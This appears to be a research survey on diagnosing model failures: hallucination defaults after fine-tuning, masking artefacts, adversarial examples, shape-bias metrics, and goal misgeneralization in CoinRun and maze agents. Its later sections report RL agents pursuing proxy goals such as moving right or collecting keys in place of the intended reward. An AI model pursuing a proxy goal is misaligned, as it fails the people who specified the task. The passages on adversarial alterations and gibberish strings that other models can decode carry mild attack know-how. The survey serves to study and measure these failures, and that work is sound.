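Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar drift in Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Their test questions looked ordinary but were about things the model had not learned before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. On new questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. Someone who did not know about the fine-tuning data might conclude that the model preferred the middle options.

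In this case the model's default reply came from the labels on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not from the training labels as a whole. When Kang, Wallace and colleagues labelled those examples "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A comparison model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and it gave the reply about equally often however familiar the question was. Rewards could also set the default. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. The model guessed when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

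Work on newer models supports parts of this account and complicates others. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that as tasks became harder for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, for instance through more advanced mathematics or a longer text, activity in the final layer became concentrated in fewer dimensions. They attribute this to unfamiliarity, because in a small model trained from scratch, activity became more evenly spread for the patterns it mastered. This is only a partial counterpart to shrinking features, because their main measure, the share of squared activity in the most active dimensions, stays the same if everything shrinks by the same factor. The pattern is also clear only across whole datasets, because single examples are noisy.

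Typing errors have a different effect. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a network's internal activity into a list of more interpretable features. In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. Suresh and colleagues regard the extra features as spurious. The typos may have added misleading features more than they weakened the usable signal. This doesn't contradict the findings of Jin and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured how activity is spread in the final layer at the last position in the text, while Suresh and colleagues counted features over the whole text at an earlier layer.

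Typos also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With a typo in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of the OpenAI model's reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. Suresh and colleagues could not examine the internals of OpenAI's models, so they could not tell whether extra features explain that model's drop.

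A network's internal activity does not always reveal what an input contained. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes feeding pure noise to the image-processing part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Many of the features the researchers extracted from the resulting activity were interpretable, meaning that the images that activated a feature most strongly had related labels. A tester who found a "dog" feature active on a badly distorted picture therefore could not conclude that anything dog-like had survived the distortion.

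### When the edit supplies its own evidence

Testers often black out part of a picture to find out whether a classifier needs it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues did this to ImageNet photographs and had a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classify them. When they blacked out small squares of a flatworm photograph, the network labelled it a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they covered. When they blacked out half of each picture at random, the network's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

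The network was probably responding to the black squares, which look something like a crossword grid. Drift towards a constant guess explains its answers less well, because its answers on the intact photographs were spread roughly evenly over the classes, so a blind guess should not single out mazes. The squares are an edit artefact, a by-product of the editing method that itself influences the output. The answer "crossword puzzle" reveals a reliance on grid-like patterns, but it is no evidence about which part of a flatworm the network uses. The network changed its answers quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, its new answers mostly had little to do with the original subject.

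Jain and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and turns each one into a token. It can work with an incomplete set of tokens, so they deleted the tokens for the unwanted squares instead of blacking the squares out. The transformer kept labeling the picture "flatworm", or in one case "sea slug". Because both the network and the edit changed, this comparison does not show that transformers are unaffected by black squares. The ResNet's predictions changed less readily after it was retrained on pictures with half of their squares blacked out.

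The artefact can also spoil tools that explain a network's decisions. One such tool, LIME, hides different parts of a picture and ranks them by their effect on the answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours, and the rankings for the ResNet agreed hardly more than random rankings would. A tester can easily check for this problem by changing the fill colour, because a real reliance on the flatworm's head should show up whether the patch hiding it is black or grey.

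*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) still found the problem in a vision transformer that classifies brain scans. The model correctly found a tumour in the clean scan, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers covered irrelevant areas with black squares and left the tumour visible. Its answers leaned towards "healthy" even when the squares avoided the central region, where tumours were most likely. The researchers found related biases in Llama 3.1 8B when they replaced words in medical questions with a placeholder, and in XGBoost, a method for data in tables. XGBoost has its own way of handling missing values, but this seemed to make the bias worse on two of the medical datasets.

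Sridhar and colleagues then left each model unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its output scores, so that the answer on a masked input would match the answer on the intact one. This removed much of the bias, and they concluded that the bias is often superficial. If so, some of these failures are shallow breakdowns, in which evidence of the tumour still reaches the output scores but is outweighed by a bias towards "healthy". Their measure of bias supports that reading only weakly, because it compares how often each answer occurs before and after masking, and a correction could restore those frequencies while still getting individual scans wrong. Accuracy would be better evidence, but they describe the corrected models' accuracy as improved in one place and comparable in another.

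### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier's wrong answers on adversarial examples (slightly altered pictures) often make sense given what it has learned, even though these answers seem to be the clearest case of senseless behaviour.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst small change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using a useful feature even if the feature isn't robust.

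Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features, using CIFAR-10 and a reduced form of ImageNet. They first trained a classifier in the usual way. For each training picture, they then picked a target class, altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave that class, and changed the label to match. In one version they chose each target class at random, and in the other the true class determined it, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a frog. To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

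| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that learned from the collection in the last row that things that look like dogs are frogs would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. Since the new classifier got 43.7% right, it must have learned a good deal from the invisible alterations, and these must resemble patterns in real photographs of frogs. The first classifier's answer on an altered dog therefore revealed a real reliance, and it looked senseless only because people cannot see the pattern the classifier relied on.

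The random version is weaker evidence because the alterations may also carry faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples have no useful pattern behind them. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers of the same type from different random starting points, then searched for alterations that would fool the original classifier but not the other ten. These alterations fooled the original 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. Alterations made by the standard method fooled a newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed target classes. A classifier trained on the new alterations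 learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes, and it got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, against 23.7% for one trained on the standard alterations.

Nakkiran also trained networks to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, a task with no subtle patterns to exploit. The pictures had a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly all test pictures after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fault came from fitting the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

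Adversarial pictures are the other exception to the drift that Kang, Setlur and colleagues report. On altered digits, the features inside their network were larger than on normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the default. This fits the idea that the network was responding to strong evidence, but does not prove it. An attack that exploits a bug could also produce large features, and the researchers tried only one kind of attack.

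Later researchers have tried to sort individual adversarial examples into these two types. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied a stricter test of usefulness, based on whether a network could learn good general representations from the invisible features alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 and got the same pattern. With fixed target classes, accuracy was 33.4% after training on standard alterations and 7.8% after training on Nakkiran's kind.

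Crawford and colleagues also offer two checks that do not depend on whether an answer looks sensible to people. One is to train several copies of the classifier from different starting points and see whether the alteration affects them too. By this measure, bugs were about 40% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by 3 steps on a scale of 255, but almost none when it could change by 8. The other check is to flip, crop, rotate or recolour the altered picture slightly. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct one. If only one copy learned a real pattern, the first check would make its reliance on that pattern look like a bug. Another limit is that the experiments used convolutional networks on small pictures.

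There is some evidence of the same phenomenon in language models. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like gibberish but that a model can translate back into a given sentence. In one example, a sentence about a company's share price becomes a jumble of code fragments, broken words and bits of German. They then gave other models, which had played no part in the search, invented facts written as such strings and asked questions about them. These models averaged 80% correct, compared with 98% when the facts were in plain English and 54% when the researchers only shuffled the words and added stray symbols. This result is weaker than the one for images, because many of the original words are still legible in the jumble.

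Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in gibberish form, paired with normal answers, and these models did about as well as models trained on the plain versions. But the models may have learned mostly from the normal answers. On two of the question sets, Llama 3 8B scored higher after training with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions, than after training with the plain ones. The questions about invented facts are better evidence, because the models could find the answers only in the strings.

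## Cue-conflict images when the model recognises neither cue

The usual score in a cue-conflict test can hide a breakdown of ability because it counts only answers that match one of the two cues. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "oven", the answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, so it is left out of the score. A large number of these neither-responses strongly suggests that the network can't recognise what the images show.

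Geirhos and colleagues built their 1,280 pictures from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, both covering the same 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and oven. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur, and the texture for a bottle was a crowd of bottles. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five hybrids for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, then left out the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and had to click on one of 16 icons, guessing if they were unsure. The researchers converted the networks' predictions over ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

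Their measure is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. The formula leaves out answers that match neither, so the ratio can be the same whether a network matched a cue on every trial or on one trial in ten. Geirhos and colleagues separately show the proportion of all trials that matched either cue, in small bars beside their main chart.

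### What guessing does to the ratio

Suppose a network recognises neither cue in these pictures and defaults to answering "cat" every time. Of the 1,200 pictures with a real conflict, 75 have a cat's shape and 75 have a cat's texture, so the network matches each cue 75 times and its shape bias is exactly 50%. It looks like a network that weighs the two cues equally, although 1,050 of its 1,200 answers match neither. A network that picks one of the 16 categories at random would get about the same score.

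Guesses also distort the shape bias of a network that recognises some of the pictures. If a network recognises the texture on 40% of trials and the shape on 10%, and guesses at random on the other half, its correct guesses add about 3 percentage points to each count, so its shape bias is 23%. If damage then reduces recognition to 8% of trials for texture and 2% for shape, the network still recognises texture four times as often as shape, but the extra guesses raise its shape bias to 36%. Someone who saw only the shape bias would report that the damage had made the network rely more on shape.

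*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of what the ratio hides. A model that matches the shape on 8% of trials and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that matches them on 80% and 20%. But the first model matches neither cue on 90% of trials, while the second always matches one of them.

### How the label set changes the count

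The number of neither-responses depends partly on which answers the tester allows. ImageNet networks learn to choose among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test considers only the classes that belong to its 16 categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose three most probable labels for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the tester removes "rabbit" from the list, the network's answer changes from "rabbit" to "cat", and if the picture has a cat's outline, the tester counts this as a decision based on shape.

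With all labels allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet matched the shape on 4% of trials and the texture on 21%, on average, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither cue. With restricted labels, the averages rose to 20% and 30%, and half the answers still matched neither.

The ratio formed from these averages is 16% (4/25) with all labels and 40% (20/50) with restricted ones. These figures may differ from the average shape bias across networks, so they don't establish that the choice of label set alone more than doubles it. For example, if one network matches shape on 1% of trials and texture on 9%, and another matches each on 40%, their shape biases are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. The ratio formed from their average accuracies is 46%, because the second network contributes far more matches.

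The results for individual networks show a much smaller change. A ResNet-50's shape bias was 19% with all labels and 22% with restricted labels, and the average over the 14 convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues list rose only from about 17% to 19%. Unequal numbers of matches can't explain the gap between 19% and the combined figure of 40%, because only one of the 14 networks had a restricted shape bias above 30%, and a single network can't supply enough matches to raise the combined figure that far. The published averages and ratios therefore seem inconsistent. For ordinary networks, it is safer to conclude that restricting the labels turns many neither-responses into apparent matches but changes the shape bias by only a few points.

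The effect can be larger for unusual networks. Kim and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small alterations designed to fool it. One of the most heavily trained versions had a shape bias of 90% with all labels and 74% with restricted labels. The restriction lowered this network's score but raised the standard ResNet-50's. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the restriction led to more guesses.

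### Can people recognise the two cues?

A neither-response may result from a flaw in the picture. The repainting software does not control how much of each source survives, and in some pictures one cue is almost invisible. Kim and colleagues show an unrecognisable keyboard covered in elephant texture and a bear hidden by a pattern of clocks.

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the original cue-conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

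These figures also bear on the human results. People's shape bias of 96% in the original experiment may overstate their preference for shape, because someone who cannot make out a texture cannot choose it. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture. The participants still had a substantial shape bias, and the researchers concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. Illegible textures could also explain part of that result.

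Kim and colleagues made a replacement set of 6,000 pictures, each with only one cue. For shape, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they took patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. They used 20 new categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. A separate group of 66 people named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.79. Convolutional networks, choosing from the full set of labels, averaged 46% on the shape pictures and 63% on the texture pictures.

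These results are much better than 4% and 21%, but the task was easier because the new pictures, unlike the old ones, do not set two cues against each other. The networks still failed on more than half of the shape pictures, so the pictures are still somewhat unfamiliar to them.

### A score based on rank

Kim and colleagues replaced the ratio with a score that gives partial credit. For each picture, they find the position $r$ of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels, and they average the reciprocal of that position over the $N$ pictures that carry the cue:

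$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label earns 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. If a network ranks the correct labels for four pictures 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th, its sensitivity is the average of the four scores, 0.44, although its accuracy is only 25%. Shape and texture each get their own score, so a network can do well or badly on both. The researchers still calculate a preference by dividing one score by the sum of the two, but both scores remain visible.

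BagNet-9 can use only tiny patches of a picture, so it has almost no access to overall shape. As expected, its sensitivity was 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. A standard ResNet-50 scored about 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, with no sign of the strong texture bias found in the original test.

The heavily adversarially trained ResNet-50 shows most clearly why the separate scores matter. Its shape bias on the old pictures was more than three times that of the standard network, but it was less sensitive to both shape (0.43) and texture (0.50). On this evidence, it had not become better at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced the precision of networks' internal numbers, down to 2 bits. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs and less sensitive to both cues, while their shape bias on the old pictures rose. This resembles the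 imaginary damaged network above, whose ratio rose because it was guessing more.

However, the new scores have their own weaknesses. The shape pictures and texture pictures show different categories, so comparing the two scores means comparing how well a network recognises hourglasses from contours with how well it recognises strawberries from patches. The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, most of the effects they had expected from shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. Because each picture has only one cue, the scores measure what a network can recognise, not which cue it would follow if it recognised both.

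In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues also object that shape bias goes up when a network gets worse at texture. Their test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both animals, so an answer that matches neither counts as a failure. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 24%, and one trained to match pictures with text scored 78%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

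Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on repainted pictures. Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of training had little or no effect on their score. But Kim and colleagues found that a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures became more sensitive to shape by their measure, scoring 0.73. These results are compatible, because a network can get better at detecting local contours without getting better at using the arrangement of an object's parts. "More shape-biased" can therefore describe several different changes.

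### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may favour a cue in a cue-conflict image because the cue is conspicuous there, even if the network relies on something else in ordinary photographs. Their test therefore avoids conflicting cues. They start with a photograph that the network recognises, weaken one feature, and measure how much accuracy remains. Each picture has a single correct answer, so the test counts every response.

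They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, in five versions:

- the original photograph,
- the photograph cut into a 3 × 3 grid of squares and shuffled, which disrupts the overall shape,
- the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel,
- a smoothed version that blurs texture but keeps the main edges, and
- a greyscale version.

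Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names or pressed a "not clear" button, so they did not have to guess. Similarly, the researchers counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three of the networks kept.

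| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling squares of the image reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the texture did. If the model had relied mainly on texture, the shuffled photographs should have been easy, because the texture inside each square was intact. Burgert and colleagues base their argument against the texture bias on this result, and add that better training reduces the dependence on local shape. They suggest that the original test may have detected reliance on local shape, since its texture images contain pieces of contour as well as surface patterns. The result depends on the kind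 of image, though, because networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture.

The comparison between 28% and 80% is not entirely fair, because the two edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked their edits with simple image statistics and found that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the network's performance more. Another experiment partly makes up for this. When they suppressed two features at once, networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

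Suppression tests also have the problem of unnatural inputs. A network may fail on a shuffled photograph because it needed the missing contours, or because the borders between the squares, an artefact of the edit, interfere with recognition. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the borders from a shuffled photograph onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling cut it to 7%. They rightly infer that artefacts do not explain the whole effect, but artefacts evidently explain a good part of it. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 91% with the borders and 35% with shuffling, so its result is better evidence of reliance on shape.

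Kim and colleagues criticise this work on three grounds. One is that it does not fully account for low-level texture. This is fair, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind. Another is that it remains tied to ratio-based measures. This objection is weaker, because each percentage in the table compares a network's accuracy with its own accuracy on intact photographs, and a network can score high or low on every feature. The percentages don't show the starting accuracy, but Burgert and colleagues report it separately, and it is 95% for the basic ResNet-50.

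The third criticism comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues took families of networks whose training should have made them favour shape and checked whether each test detected the change. Their own test detected it in all four families. Burgert and colleagues' suppression test did not, and even for networks trained specifically to use shape, it showed either no change or a move towards texture. This result counts against the suppression test only if the training worked as intended. Kim and colleagues assumed that it had, so the experiment mainly shows that the two tests disagree.

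### The case for the original ratio

Shape bias measures how likely a network's answer is to match the shape, given that the answer matches one of the two cues. An answer that matches neither cue contains little information about which one the network would favour if it recognised both, so there is a good reason to leave such answers out.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio this way in tests of vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. The models chose from the 16 categories. The researchers report cue accuracy, the share of answers that match either cue, alongside each shape bias. They point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture in which it detected the texture, and that cue accuracy would show this. OpenAI's GPT-4V refused to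 answer about 10% of the questions, which lowered its cue accuracy but did not affect its shape bias.

The paper's best evidence for treating the ratio as a preference comes from changing the prompt. Asking for the shape or the texture, or using prompts that another language model had optimised, could move one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% with little change in cue accuracy. The model recognised about as many pictures as before but reported a different cue, which is hard to explain as a breakdown of ability.

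How much we can learn from the ratio therefore depends on how many answers it leaves out. The table below shows the separate shares calculated for two of the models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, alongside Kim and colleagues' averages and the imaginary network that always answers "cat".

| | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | 6% | 6% | 88% | 50% |
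| Convolutional networks, all labels | 4% | 21% | 75% | 16% |
| GPT-4V | 33% | 36% | 30% | 48% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 55% | 35% | 9% | 61% |

GPT-4V and the network that always answers "cat" have almost the same shape bias, but only GPT-4V's score reflects much recognition of the pictures. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat, an open vision-language model, is based on more than nine tenths of the trials, so it is a reasonable summary of the model's preference. The convolutional networks' shape bias is based on a quarter of the trials. Those may be the pictures in which the texture happened to be clear, so the networks' preference might not hold for the rest.

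### What to report

Researchers still use cue-conflict images to compare training methods. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, reports that adding language guidance shifts image models markedly from texture towards shape. Such a shift could come from better shape recognition, worse texture recognition or more guessing, and the ratio of shape to texture answers is not enough to tell which.

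A report on such a test should therefore state shape accuracy and texture accuracy separately, as shares of all trials, along with the neither rate and the labels the model could choose from. A comparison of the neither rate with the rate expected from guessing, which is 87.5% with 16 equally likely categories, is also useful.

The report should also give the model's accuracy on each cue alone, in pictures made by the same method as the hybrids. For the elephant-skinned cat, these might be a cat's outline filled with a pattern that belongs to no category, and a sheet of elephant skin with no outline. If the model recognises both and labels the hybrid an elephant, the result shows a preference for texture. If it recognises the skin but not the outline, it could not have chosen the cat by its shape, so the result measures which cues it can recognise. If it recognises each cue alone but labels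 the hybrid an oven, combining the cues has probably caused a breakdown.

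## Game-playing agents: sorting failures and adding controls

A game-playing agent leaves a record of everything it did in an episode, whereas a classifier produces only one label for each picture. Langosco and colleagues used such records to sort failures in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only points available. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels they placed it at a random spot that the agent could reach.

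### Sorting episodes in CoinRun

The agents-and-devices calculation isn't practical in a game this large, so Langosco and colleagues sorted episodes by how they ended. They counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. This rule is sensible because an agent whose abilities had failed would seldom avoid every hazard on the way to the end.

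However, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck episodes on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and wrong-goal episodes on the test levels. The capability figure therefore measures how well the agent normally plays, not whether moving the coin made it clumsier. There is little reason to expect that it did, since the hazards are of the same kind as before. Counting deaths on both sets of levels would help show whether it did. If the agent died in 5% of training levels and 6% of test levels, moving the coin would have barely affected its skill, whereas a rise to 40% would mean that many of the test failures were breakdowns of ability.

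An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and used this as a baseline. Suppose the baseline is 70 misses in 100 levels, and the real agent misses 60. It collected 40 coins, but an agent that ignored coins would have collected 30, so only the other ten suggest that the coin has some influence. In the actual results, even an agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than the baseline predicts, so "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

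Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. This also helps with the diagnosis, because it shows that the same kind of network can learn to collect coins in odd places, so the test levels were not too confusing for it.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. The researchers also had a program choose training levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score.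 A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret on those levels, so the program selects more of them. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner game.

Some of the test levels were impossible to solve, so the researchers used agents trained only on levels that separate the two goals to show the highest score to expect. Without that benchmark, an observer might attribute a failure to the agent's goal or lack of skill when no agent could have reached the cheese.

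### Moving right or going to the wall

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall. A solid wall stops it in the same place either way. Langosco and colleagues separated the two explanations by making the wall passable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

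Moving right is probably also the agent's most common action in training, so its behavior beyond the wall, where it had never been before, could be partly a default output. Its choice at the wall is better evidence because the view there is much more familiar.

The agent's network has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, the estimate was highest just before it reached the wall, but it kept going. The critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall and the actor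 had learned to go right, but neither tracked the coin.

Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The actor does not need the critic to choose its moves during a test, so the disagreement between actor and critic is not a sign of breakdown.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the mismatch less surprising. The researchers gave the actor and the critic separate networks in the collection of games that includes CoinRun. With separate networks, the actor's features held more information about which action had led from one moment to the next, and less about how the two moments were related. The critic's features changed in the opposite direction. In Langosco and colleagues' work, the actor and critic learned different proxies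 even though they shared their image-processing layers.

### Episodes that end with neither object

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour more than shape. They left out episodes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They mention that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but don't say whether the 102 episodes include those cases.

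The agent reached the gem in about 91 of the 102 episodes, or 89%. If it got stuck in some of the other 11, it chose the gem in more than 89% of the episodes where it made a choice. If the researchers instead excluded stuck episodes from the 102, the effect depends on how many there were and why they happened. Adding 10 episodes that ended in a corner would lower the gem's share to 81% of all episodes, and adding 30 would lower it to 69%. Excluding them doesn't bias the result if getting stuck was unrelated to which object the agent was after. If the agent got stuck more often on its way to the line, 89% is too high. But even if it was heading for the line in every stuck episode, it would take 80 of them to bring the gem's share down to half, and "occasionally" can hardly mean 80. We can therefore be fairly confident that the agent preferred the gem, but less certain how strongly. Chance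 variation alone leaves a range of roughly 82% to 94%.

The researchers describe excluding mazes where the line blocks the way to the gem, but not mazes where the gem blocks the way to the line. The second kind must sometimes occur, because their method of building mazes leaves exactly one route between any two squares. Suppose each kind makes up 20 mazes out of 100. Excluding the first kind leaves 80 mazes, and in 20 of those the agent reaches the gem first whatever it prefers. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first 62.5% of the time, and a score of 89% would mean a preference of about 85% in the mazes with a free choice. The correction is small, but a tester could avoid it by excluding both kinds.

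A stuck agent may also be pursuing a goal, as in Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Under the rule from CoinRun, such an episode would count as a failure of capability, but it is better described as the agent pursuing keys and failing to recognise that these ones could not be collected.

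Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, kept "neither" as a separate outcome. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some of them on two different objects in turn. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time after 200 steps. From these results they calculated Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

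$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Running out of time counts as a third outcome, with its score set at zero. If an object has a negative score, the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach it. The table gives results for two imaginary agents.

| | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches neither | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agent | 60 | 20 | 20 | 191 | 0 |
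| Mostly inactive agent | 6 | 2 | 92 | −474 | −665 |

Both agents reach A three times as often as B, so a ratio like shape bias would be 75% for both. Both also have a 191-point gap between their scores for A and B, but the second agent's negative scores show that it seldom reaches anything.

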